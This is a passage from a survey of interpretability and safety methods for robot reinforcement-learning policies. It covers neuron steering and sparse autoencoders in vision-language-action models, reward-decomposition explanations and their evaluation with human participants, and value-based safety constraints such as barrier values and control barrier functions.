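**Mechanistic interpretability** is the search for the features and circuits inside a network that cause its output. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to something, such as the gripper being about to close, and a circuit is a set of connected features. When researchers find a possible feature, they alter it while the network is running to see whether the action changes as expected.

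Most of the recent robot work studies vision-language-action (VLA) models. Most of these models learn by copying demonstrations, so the findings may not carry over to the smaller networks trained with reinforcement learning to walk or navigate.

Because VLA models are built from models that process language, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, could label individual neurons with the words each made more likely. They then held groups of 10 or 20 related neurons at a fixed high value. In simulation, activating "fast" neurons made a robot arm move 28% further on average than activating "slow" ones, though the effect varied from almost nothing to large.

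On a real arm carrying a toy penguin, the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, while the "high" neurons and randomly chosen neurons made little difference. In a second task, the "slow" neurons led to the smallest movement commands, but the researchers only calculated these commands while the arm followed the unaltered ones. The test doesn't show whether the arm could finish its task at the slower speed. Häon and colleagues add that a group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can shift between tasks.

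One neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A **sparse autoencoder** tries to separate them by describing the activations with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It approximates the activations $x$ as a sum of fixed directions $u_i$, each with a strength $\alpha_i$ that is usually zero:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i$$

Training adjusts the directions and strengths to minimise

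$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i$$

The first term penalises a poor approximation and the second penalises using many features.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, use sparse autoencoders to explain why robots fail. They name a feature only if a recorded fact, such as "the bowl is in the gripper", is true almost every time the feature is active, and the name must stay accurate in new attempts. For features related to the robot's next movement, they also hold the feature at a high value and watch the arm. In the VLA model OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 types of movement. Without the intervention, the arm moved in the named way in at most 25% of steps, and the intervention raised this to at least 92%. Random features of the same strength did not steer the arm.

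The named features can separate faults that look identical from outside. If a gripper closes just short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. Ahmed and colleagues check whether the "closing" feature is active while the "near the bowl" feature is not. If so, they report that the robot closed too early. This diagnosis depends partly on a feature being inactive, which is weaker evidence than a feature being active, because their naming rule allows a "near the bowl" feature to be inactive sometimes when the gripper is near the bowl.

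Researchers disagree about how many features have a general meaning. According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier study by Swann and colleagues found that at most one feature in ten was general and the rest were tied to a narrow set of scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this result to the earlier study's method, which averaged all the activations for each camera frame. The disagreement matters because a feature tied to one aisle can't explain what the robot does in another.

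### Replaying one task during another

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, altered much more of the network at once. They recorded a robot's activations during one task, then inserted them while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. In simulation, the VLA model $\pi_{0.5}$ repeated the recorded movement in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The result varied by model and measure. For GR00T N1.5, the figure was 57% when the researchers compared movement commands and 7% when they compared the robot's hand velocity.

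They repeated the experiment with $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real arm, using one task that involved stacking blocks and another that involved putting a soft toy in a bowl:

| What the researchers inserted | Stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| Nothing | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| A random pattern of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

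Next, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. With the recorded activations inserted, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, sometimes closing on empty air. Grant and colleagues conclude that the model stores movements towards fixed coordinates, not towards objects. This fairly describes the two late layers whose activations they replaced, but the complete network could track the object, since the arm went to the new position without the insertion.

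The same study shows that a network can contain information that has little effect on what the robot does. A simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the late layers of every language-using model with over 99% accuracy. Yet when the researchers told $\pi_{0.5}$ *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines how the parts of $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 that generate actions respond to altered instructions, in an attempt to trace where instructions lose their effect.

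### Plans inside a game-playing agent

Some of the clearest evidence from networks trained by reinforcement learning comes from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which studies a Sokoban agent that pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The researchers guessed that if the agent planned ahead, it would track the direction from which it would next enter each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square.

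The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict these directions from the 32 activations at each square. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the game board, so the network had already computed much of what is needed to predict the agent's moves. The predicted routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before starting.

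To test whether the agent used these plans, they built 200 levels in which it could walk by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. It normally chose the short one. At each step, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. These are the shares of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, when they altered the last of its three layers:

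| Route | With the probe's patterns | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56% against 32%. Still, when the researchers altered the agent's plan, it usually took the unusual route they had predicted. The game made this easier because each square on the board corresponds to a fixed place in the network. A robot that receives LiDAR readings may have no such correspondence, and researchers would first have to guess what its plans consist of. The researchers found similar signs of planning in a second game and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

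### What an intervention can settle

Even a successful intervention shows only what can trigger a behaviour, not why training favoured it. If strengthening a "person" feature makes the factory robot swing wide, the engineer knows that the feature can trigger the swerve. Training might have favoured the swerve because of a penalty for collisions or one for startling people, and the engineer would have to look at the rewards to find out.

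An intervention also shows what a feature *can* do, which may differ from what it did on a particular occasion. A robot might slow down for reasons unrelated to its "slow" neurons. The engineer could replay the swerve with the "person" feature switched off, but if the robot still swerved, that would not prove the feature irrelevant. Grant and colleagues found that switching off a single feature made no difference in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, probably because several features carried the same information.

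A description of the network can also seem nearly complete yet omit something essential. Grant and colleagues replaced some of $\pi_{0.5}$'s activations with a sparse autoencoder's approximation that captured over 95% of their variation. The robot's success rate fell from 90% to 3%. The approximation had averaged over the 50 parts of each planned movement, which blurred the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. A list of named features could just as easily omit a rare, dangerous response, and testing the features in familiar scenes might never reveal it.

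But watching the robot explains even less, since the two possible gripper faults look the same on video. An account of the network's internal activity can be tested, because it predicts what will happen if someone alters a particular feature. The Sokoban agent, for example, could have kept to the short route after the intervention, which would have counted against the account. Interventions also let researchers study situations that would be too dangerous to stage, for example by activating a "person" feature while the robot drives down an empty aisle.

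To test whether the worker caused the swerve, the engineer could remove the worker from the recorded LiDAR scan, fill in the empty aisle behind, and run the network again. If the network still steers left, the robot would have swerved without the worker there. If it steers straight, the worker caused the swerve, and the engineer can look inside the network to find out whether it was responding to a person or would have done the same for a pillar.

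## Trials on robots and with people

An engineer can test whether the worker caused the swerve, but an explanation also has to make sense to the person who asked for it. Researchers have built reward decomposition into simulated robots that pick up objects, land and drive around warehouses, but they judged the explanations themselves. Most of the evidence about how other people use such explanations comes from games.

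### Simulated robots that give reasons

*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of continuous actions by having the robot learn only where to act. A simulated arm works from an overhead image of its table, 320 by 160 pixels in size. Choosing a pixel triggers a ready-made movement that picks up whatever is there. For each reward component, a separate network gives every pixel a Q-value. The robot adds up each pixel's Q-values and chooses the pixel with the highest total. As in drQ, the Q-values for all components assume the same next action.

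They also trained a simulated drone to choose landing spots in the same way:

| Robot | Reward components | Correct choices, split values | Correct choices, single value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm picking up cubes | Shape: 1 for a cube, 0 for a bowl. Colour: from 0 for red to 1 for purple | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Drone landing on blocks | Flatness: 1 if the surface tilts by 5 degrees or less. Colour: 1 if it isn't grey | 90% | 90% |

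Splitting the value function did not obviously hurt performance, but the drone's 90% success rate represents only nine good landings in ten runs, with one choice per run.

The values determine which object the arm picks up, so an explanation based on them is faithful about that choice, but it doesn't cover how the arm moves. Lu and colleagues think the choice is what people care about. Someone who asks a robot to find a container for a piece of cake may wonder why it chose a plate over a bowl, but probably not how it moved its joints.

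The explanation starts as a bar chart that compares the chosen pixel with the best pixel for each component. A template can turn the chart into a sentence, or ChatGPT can answer questions about the numbers. In one example, the arm chose a blue cube over a red one:

| Object | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

ChatGPT answered that the blue cube's higher colour value outweighed the red cube's higher shape value. The arithmetic is right, but both objects are cubes, so picking up either one earns the same shape reward. The red cube's higher value must come from something else, such as a better chance of a firm grip, the cubes the robot is likely to pick up later, or an error in the estimate. A listener could easily conclude that the red cube had a better shape, and ChatGPT couldn't correct them because it had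 only the numbers and a description of the task.

The warehouse robot in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Iucci, Hata and colleagues, 2021) has to decide how fast to drive near people and obstacles. Iucci's master's thesis, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios* (2021), describes the system, which uses deep Q-learning with five types of reward. The thesis suggests that a reward type can cover something such as distance to an obstacle, forward speed, turning speed or direction. For each decision, an engineer can see the reward differences between two actions and the minimal sufficient explanation. A second method answers questions about the whole policy in plain language.

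An earlier version of the robot kept slowing down, which was safe but inefficient. After Iucci changed the algorithm, the robot varied its actions more and in most cases chose one of the best available. The explanations also exposed weaknesses in its policy. The thesis concludes that the explanations built trust in the robot's choices, but the trust that grew was the developer's. The results cover the robot's rewards and actions, not how warehouse workers reacted to it.

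### What counts as understanding

Asking people whether an explanation helped is easy, but they may feel that they understand a robot and still be wrong about it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation. For the factory robot, their main tests for debugging might look like this:

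| Test | A question to ask | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will it pass the worker or wait? | People may guess correctly, and one action reveals little about a long trip |
| Goal | Did it learn to save time or energy? | Researchers must train several robots with different rewards |
| Subgoal | Will it collect a part or recharge next? | Nobody agrees on how to define a subgoal |
| Counterfactual | What would have to change for it to wait? | Finding the smallest sufficient change takes a lot of computation |

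The test also has to suit the explanation. If an explanation states that the robot is about to wait, people asked to predict its next action can simply repeat what they read. *ReShap* (2026) comes close to this problem. Its 50 participants received a decision tree and some situations from Ms. Pac-Man, and had to work out which action the tree would give. This measures how easily people can follow the tree, but not whether they understand the neural policy it stands in for.

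Two other tests are closer to the decisions an engineer makes. In one, people choose the better of two robots, which shows whether an explanation would lead someone to deploy the right one. But people can pass by spotting a single obvious difference, without knowing why either robot acts as it does. In the other, people look for a fault. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Olson and colleagues with a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship. Showing non-experts how the game would have to change for the agent to act differently raised the share who found the fault from 57% to 90%.

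Gyevnar and Towers would still ask people for their opinions, partly to find those who are confident and wrong. A worker who confidently but wrongly expects a robot to stop is in more danger than one who isn't sure. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) applies this approach to bystanders. Participants watch ten clips of a robot moving near people, each about ten seconds long. After each clip they predict what the robot will do next, then separately rate how confident they are and how much they trust the robot.

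Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that receives no explanation, or only a description of the robot's next action. Without such a group, researchers can't tell whether people learned from the explanation or would have guessed the answer anyway.

### Reward bars in a strategy game

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) included a group that received no explanations. The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack an object in one of four areas of the map. The agent had learned six reward components, for damaging or destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

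One group saw only the game. The other groups also saw saliency maps, bars showing each action's component values, or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack before seeing its choice and any explanation. To predict well, they had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions.

At the end, participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions to measure each person's **mental model**, or understanding of how the agent works. Each of four basic ideas was worth 25%, with small additions for subtler points and small deductions for mistakes. In the results below, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. The last column, calculated from the published statistics, is the share of the variation in scores associated with the explanation.

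| Comparison | People | p-value | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both explanations or neither | 61 | 0.005 | 12% |
| With or without reward bars | 124 | 0.012 | 5% |
| With or without saliency maps | 124 | 0.086 | 2% |

The second row includes people who saw both explanations. Reward bars alone were not significantly better than seeing only the game, but they did help people notice that the agent was trying to maximise its score. Of the 46 participants who wrote this, 36 had seen the bars. Saliency maps were more helpful for noticing that the agent acted differently when it was about to die.

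The bars also revealed a fault, which the researchers called "paranoia". The agent seemed to attack its own side only when it had no other option, yet its values often predicted heavy penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Because the agent had learned with decomposed SARSA, its values still included the penalties for attacking friendly forts at random during training.

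Only eight participants pointed this out, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The participant who wrote the highest-scoring description also thought the agent predicted it would do so much damage to its allies that it attacked the largest bases to die sooner. An engineer would want to know about such a fault, but most participants who saw the bars didn't mention it, and some may have taken the predicted penalties at face value.

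Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. At one decision, 77% of participants were wrong, and most of those who were right had seen reward bars. At another, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong, because the choice depended on the agent's own health, which the bars didn't show. At three decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. Some of those with both tried to use everything they had seen, while people with none relied on simple rules, such as attacking the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, although they had at least eight minutes for each decision.

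### When the chart contains the answer

People did better with reward bars when the question was about the agent's priorities. Septon and colleagues trained agents with different priorities in a driving simulator and in Ms. Pac-Man. They asked people which of two reward types, such as driving fast and keeping right, the agent preferred, or whether it was indifferent. After screening, 127 people remained in the driving study and 159 in the Pac-Man study. Participants saw either short videos of the agent or still images with reward bars. The moments shown were either typical or selected by a method called HIGHLIGHTS, which picks those where the choice of action matters most.

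In both studies, the people with reward bars identified significantly more of the agents' preferences. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars brought no significant improvement overall. It may have helped with close comparisons. One driving agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. These are the shares of people who identified its preference:

| Moments shown | Videos | Images with reward bars |
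|---|---|---|
| Typical | 18% | 44% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 55% |

With three possible answers, guessing would be right about a third of the time, so the people who watched videos did worse than chance.

The task strongly favoured the bars, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. To judge whether an agent gives more weight to speed or lanes, a participant can often just compare the heights of two bars. In Pac-Man, the researchers had determined each agent's preferences partly from its Q-values, so participants could answer correctly partly by reading the same numbers in the same way. The study shows that people with no training in AI can read a component chart after a short introduction, but not that they could predict what the agent would do or find a fault.

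The bars also didn't make people more satisfied or confident than the videos did, even though people gave more correct answers with the bars. Ratings alone would not have shown this benefit.

Showing people the consequences of an action might make the bars more useful. According to Rachum and colleagues, a 2024 study of a driving agent combined reward bars with demonstrations of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Together, they worked better than either explanation alone. In the factory, the worker might see a simulation of the robot waiting, next to a chart of the time it would have lost.

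### Guessing the goal and finding the fault

More recent tests ask harder questions. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of one moment in the game. Each person answered four questions for each type of explanation and rated how well it had helped them understand:

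| Explanation | Correct answers | Understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Summary of expected rewards over 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The description of the next action is close to the minimal comparison that Gyevnar and Towers recommend. People rated it almost as highly as the video, but gave about half as many correct answers with it. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on this description, they were right 21% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing.

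The reward summaries worked mainly for the agent that was trying to lose a life, whose goal people identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify its goal from the minus sign. For the other three goals, the average was about 30%. This result counts against the idea that an agent's expected rewards are easier to understand than its behaviour, because people learned more from watching the agent act. But the summaries didn't label the rewards by type. With labels such as "dots" and "ghosts", most people could probably have read the goal from the chart, and the test would have had the same weakness as Septon's.

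Video can also help people find faults, especially if they can choose what to watch. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that finds clips of a driving agent to match a request, such as starting in lane 1 behind another car and ending in lane 4. In a test, 40 laypeople matched requests to clips or descriptions. They got about 90% right on four of the six questions, where guessing would give 25%. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from ignoring a condition on what happened during the clip.

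In a second study, people with some knowledge of AI tried to find faults in agents, and did better with ASQ-IT than with a fixed video summary. Rachum and colleagues add that people with the fixed summary made more correct guesses at first, and that ASQ-IT's advantage appeared only after people had used it to check their ideas. ASQ-IT therefore suits an engineer investigating a near miss, who has time to ask several questions, better than a worker in the aisle.

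Explanations can also help people predict what will happen next. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants were asked when a team of four search-and-rescue agents would do a task and what it might do next. They answered more questions correctly when the explanation included uncertain conditions and outcomes as well as certain ones. A worker might benefit from hearing that the robot will certainly deliver its part but may recharge first.

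### From players to operators and engineers

Like game players, factory workers don't need to know anything about neural networks, but they may have only seconds to interpret a robot's movement. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) notes that earlier research found numerical rewards and costs overwhelming for people when policies or environments were complex. A robot would have to select one or two reasons to give a worker, and the game studies didn't test whether people can act safely on such a short explanation.

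The type of agent matters even more. The agents in the strategy-game study and in Septon's studies chose their actions by adding up the values shown in the bars. A robot trained with PPO or SAC doesn't choose its actions this way, so a worker could understand its critic's values perfectly and still predict the wrong movement. The game results may therefore apply to Lu's arm, but not necessarily to most walking or driving robots.

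Engineers also differ from the participants in that they have the reward code, can run the robot in a simulator and can retrain it. They already know that it tries to maximise future reward, which was one of the main things the strategy-game players learned from the bars. Reward decomposition might therefore add less to their general understanding, but they are better placed to recognise a suspicious value and fix its cause. MacGlashan and colleagues did this with the landing reward in Lunar Lander, and Iucci found weaknesses in the warehouse robot. However, these were developers working on their own systems, and nobody compared them with engineers who had only the usual tools.

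Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark that would make this comparison, using an AI coding agent as the engineer. The coding agent receives a faulty reinforcement-learning agent and an explanation method, and tries to repair the fault. The repair then gets a score between 0 and 1, based on performance $P$ before and after:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{healthy}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

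Suppose a healthy factory robot makes 60 deliveries in a shift and a faulty one makes 20. If the coding agent raises the faulty robot's deliveries to 50 with reward decomposition, the score is 0.75. If the agent raises them to 40 without an explanation, the score is 0.5, so reward decomposition contributed 0.25. Rachum and colleagues expect at least one method to make some repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. They also warn that an explanation that helps a coding agent may not help a person, because the two read text and charts differently.

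Researchers could test operators by asking them to correct a robot. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people can teach a robot more efficiently if they know what it has misunderstood about the reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) runs such a test on a real Franka arm. The arm either shows people its current movement or tells them which feature of the task it is unsure about, then asks them to demonstrate the task. The researchers train a new reward function on the demonstrations and score the movements it selects on the true reward. In a factory, the same test could compare operators who see the robot pass too close to a dummy with operators who also see the robot's collision and progress values. Researchers would then measure which group's corrections lead the robot to leave more room.

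## Value functions that carry a safety constraint

Operators who see the robot's collision values might teach it to leave more room, but that doesn't establish how close it could come to someone. To establish that, a factory would need a **safety guarantee**, a proof that a stated property holds for the deployed system under stated assumptions. The property might be that the robot never touches a person while moving. The assumptions would have to cover the brakes, the sensors and the people, for example that nobody moves faster than two metres per second. The proof also has to be about something that limits the robot's actions, such as a check that every velocity command must pass before it reaches the wheels.

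A readable collision value provides none of these. It is an average over possible futures, so it sets no limit on what can happen. It depends on how people moved in training and includes no bound on how differently they might move in the factory. In a PPO or SAC robot, it also stops affecting the policy network once training ends.

A Q-learning robot does act on the value, but only as one term in a sum. In the aisle example with a discount of 0.8, the robot drives straight on despite a one-in-ten chance of hitting someone. The obvious remedy is a larger penalty. If $p$ is the chance of a collision and $C$ the size of the penalty, the robot drives straight whenever

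$$12.8\,(1-p) - 0.8\,p\,C > 8.2, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{4.6}{12.8 + 0.8\,C}$$

With the original penalty of 20, it accepts any risk below 16%. With a penalty of 1,000, it still accepts a risk of one in 180. No finite penalty brings the limit down to zero, because arriving two steps sooner is always worth some small chance of a collision.

### An infinite penalty

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, make the penalty infinite. Besides the reward $R$, the robot receives a damage signal $D$ after each step, which is 1 if something unsafe happened and 0 otherwise. The Q-value becomes

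$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\gamma^t R_{t+1} + \log(1 - D_{t+1})\right)\right]$$

The logarithm is 0 after a safe step and minus infinity after an unsafe one. An action with any chance of damage therefore has a value of minus infinity, which no amount of progress can offset.

The second term by itself defines a barrier value, $B^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \log(1 - D_{t+1})]$, which is either 0 or minus infinity. For finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount below 1, the decomposition theorem is

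$$Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + B^\pi(s,a)$$

This equation holds even though the same $Q$ appears on both sides. If the policy is safe, $B$ is 0. If it isn't, $Q$ is already minus infinity, so adding $B$ changes nothing. The more natural decomposition, into the ordinary return plus $B$, also holds, because a finite return can't offset minus infinity. The theorem is useful because $B$ doesn't involve the reward, so the robot can learn what is safe separately from what is worth doing.

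The optimal barrier $B^*$ is the barrier under the best policy for safety. It is 0 if the robot can stay safe forever after the action, and minus infinity otherwise. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows that the safe policies are exactly those that never take an action with a $B^*$ of minus infinity. An exact table of $B^*$ would therefore support a safety guarantee and a simple, faithful explanation, such as "the robot didn't drive straight on because that could have led to a collision."

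The robot has to learn the table, though, and every entry starts at 0. One instance of damage is enough to forbid an action permanently. Once every action in a state is forbidden, the ban spreads back to the actions that lead there. Until then, a dangerous action looks the same as a safe one. The later paper bounds the expected number of samples needed to find all the dangerous actions:

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le (L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log\left(|S||A|+1\right)$$

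Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $L$ is the longest delay before an unsafe action shows its damage, and $\rho$ is the probability of the rarest possible transition. With 1,000 states, four actions, a delay of nine steps and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the bound is about 3.3 million samples. If the rarest transition is a worker stepping out one time in a thousand, the bound rises to 330 million. Castellano and colleagues accept that the bound is loose and point out that finding the unsafe actions takes far fewer samples than finding a nearly optimal policy. But the robot gets no signal that its list of unsafe actions is complete. To decide when to stop sampling, an engineer needs to know $\rho$, which is hard to estimate when it depends on what people do.

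The bound also assumes that the robot can try any action in any state on demand, as in a simulator. Castellano and colleagues tested the original method in a small maze, where touching a wall counted as damage and reaching the goal earned 10. They trained 1,000 agents with this method and 1,000 with ordinary Q-learning, where the agents also received a reward of minus infinity for touching a wall. Both groups learned the route at a similar speed. The barrier agents hit walls at first, because an agent with no prior knowledge can discover a wall only by hitting it, but their collisions levelled off. The ordinary agents kept hitting walls because they still took random actions while exploring. A robot that learned about people this way would have to do so in simulation, and the guarantee would then cover only the simulated people.

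Requiring zero risk could also rule out every action, including standing still, because someone in a real aisle could walk into the robot whatever it does. $B^*$ would then be minus infinity for every action. The property above therefore covers contact only while the robot is moving. The 2021 paper also allows a fixed number of damaging events per trip, but this is more suitable for minor damage, such as scraped shelves, than for injuries to people.

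### Letting safety choose first

An alternative is to rank the robot's objectives instead of adding them up. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, let each lower-priority subtask choose only among actions that are nearly optimal for the ones above it. An action $a$ is acceptable to subtask $i$ if

$$\max_{a'} Q_i(s,a') - Q_i(s,a) \le \varepsilon_i$$

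where $\varepsilon_i$ is a threshold that the designer picks. Let $c_i$ be 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest. With $n$ subtasks, the combined value is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \ln c_i(s,a) + Q_n(s,a)$$

This has the same form as the barrier, because $\ln 1$ is 0 and $\ln 0$ is minus infinity. In the aisle, with a discount of 0.95, the collision values were −1.9 for driving straight and 0 for going round. A threshold of 0.5 rules out driving straight, however much time it would save. A threshold of 2 permits both routes, so the goal value determines which is chosen.

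Since the rule compares each action with the safest one available, it always leaves the robot something to do, even when every action carries some risk. But this makes the safety property weaker, because the rule only keeps the robot nearly as safe as it could be, and that may not be safe when all the available actions are risky.

The threshold also limits only the loss of safety at each step, and these losses can add up. If $Q_1$ holds the values of the best possible collision-avoiding policy, a robot that gives up as much as $\varepsilon$ at each step can lose a total of $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a threshold of 0.5 and a discount of 0.95, that total is 10, which is 20 times the threshold and half the penalty for a collision.

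Rietz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that has to reach the top of a map without touching an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. They first trained separate values for avoiding the obstacle and for reaching the goal, then combined them with no further training. The robot never hit the obstacle, but it sometimes drove up inside the U and got stuck, because its goal value was learned as if it could drive through the top. They then relearned the goal value from stored data, with the forbidden actions removed. With the new value, the robot drove out and around the obstacle, and did about as well as a conventional path planner.

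The comparison with other methods is good evidence against relying on weighted sums. Versions of SAC and PPO learned to avoid the obstacle nearly perfectly, then started hitting it again while they learned to reach the goal. A version of the new method that replaced the ban with a penalty did the same. Some of the alternatives reached the goal faster than the prioritised robot because they drove through the obstacle. On a simulated Franka Panda arm with nine-dimensional actions, adding the two Q-values sent the arm through a forbidden part of its workspace, while the prioritised version went around it.

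The method's proof shows that repeated updates converge to the best values for the lower-priority subtask within the permitted actions, if there are finitely many of them and the updates are exact. It doesn't cover the experiments, in which neural networks estimated the values. The robot sampled actions, discarded those that failed the test, and chose among the rest. The test limits what the robot can do, but it relies on the critic's estimate. If the critic rates driving straight at −0.3 instead of −1.9, a threshold of 0.5 lets the robot do it. Critics can be wrong by far more than that, and zero collisions in simulation doesn't bound their error elsewhere.

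Choosing the threshold also takes judgment. Rietz and colleagues suggest looking at the values in a few important situations and picking a number that excludes the bad actions. The split values help because an engineer can plot which directions the collision component forbids at any point on the map. Unlike an ordinary bar chart of component values, this plot shows a constraint that the robot obeys, but it covers only the situations that somebody thought to plot.

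### Checking a value one step at a time

Control engineers have a way to prove safety without predicting the whole future, called a **control barrier function**. It gives every state a number, $h(x)$, that has to meet two conditions. It must be negative in every unsafe state. And from any state where it is zero or more, some action must lead to a state $x'$ with

$$h(x') \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x)$$

for a fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $h$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, there has to be an action that keeps $h$ at 9 or above. The number may shrink at each step, but it never has to become negative, so a robot that always picks such an action stays safe indefinitely.

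Distance to the nearest person usually fails the second condition. A car travelling fast on ice may still be far from an obstacle but already unable to stop in time. A good barrier function must also be negative in states like this, where a collision is no longer avoidable, and that makes it hard to write by hand.

Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, derive a control barrier function from reinforcement learning. The robot earns 1 for every safe step, and the attempt ends with a reward of 0 when it enters an unsafe state. With a discount of 0.99, a state from which the robot can stay safe forever has an optimal value $V^*$ of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. If every state from which failure is unavoidable leads to failure within ten steps, none of those states has an optimal value above 9.6. Subtracting any threshold $R$ between 9.6 and 100 from the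 optimal value gives a valid barrier function, $h = V^* - R$. The proof requires each action to have only one possible result, so it doesn't cover a situation where a worker may or may not step out.

The barrier value is calculated as if the robot will do whatever is safest from now on, so it shows whether the robot can still avoid a collision. The collision component of a decomposed critic instead estimates what will happen if the robot keeps following its usual policy, which is also optimized for arriving on time.

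A learned value $V$ will also do if its error is small enough. By the theorem's formula, the error has to stay below

$$\frac{\gamma^H}{2(1-\gamma)} \approx 45$$

where $H$ is the ten-step limit. (The paper's worked example gives about 47.) An allowance of 45 on a scale of 100 sounds generous, and Tan and colleagues call it "very permissive". But the error has to stay below it in every state, without exception. The tests also used stricter settings, an $R$ of 50 and an $\alpha$ of 0.1. For those, the theorem would need an error below about 2.6.

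Measuring the error directly requires knowing the true values, so the researchers instead tested the two barrier conditions on sampled states in the cart-pole task. A standard Q-network balanced the pole almost perfectly, scoring 493 out of 500 on average, but its values met both conditions in only 48% of states. An engineer who judged the values by the policy's performance would have missed this problem. Limiting the network's output to the range from 0 to 100 raised the share to 75%. Training it on examples of unsafe states, which the cart rarely visits by itself, helped further.

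Tan and colleagues then used the values as a filter on a cart that moved at random. The cart took the proposed action if that action's Q-value was at least $R$, and otherwise took the action with the highest Q-value. Even the best filter didn't prevent every failure. They explain that their sampling supports a statistical argument rather than a proof, which is impossible when nothing is known about how the system moves. Similar filters kept three simulated walking robots upright for longer under random commands, but Tan and colleagues left formal verification of such robots to future work.

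Sampling more states would give stronger evidence but wouldn't prove that every state passes. If 10,000 random states all pass, the share that would fail is probably below 0.03%. But a robot doesn't visit states at random, and a policy that favors speed could take it through the same few failing states on every trip. Ruling out such states requires checking whole regions of states at once, which is much easier for a decision tree or similar model than for a large network.

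### Filters based on the worst moment

Barrier functions leave open where the boundary of safety lies. **Hamilton-Jacobi reachability** calculates it. The designer supplies a safety margin $h(s)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus one metre, so that a margin of zero or less counts as failure. The value of a state is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible:

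$$V(s) = \min\left\{h(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\}$$

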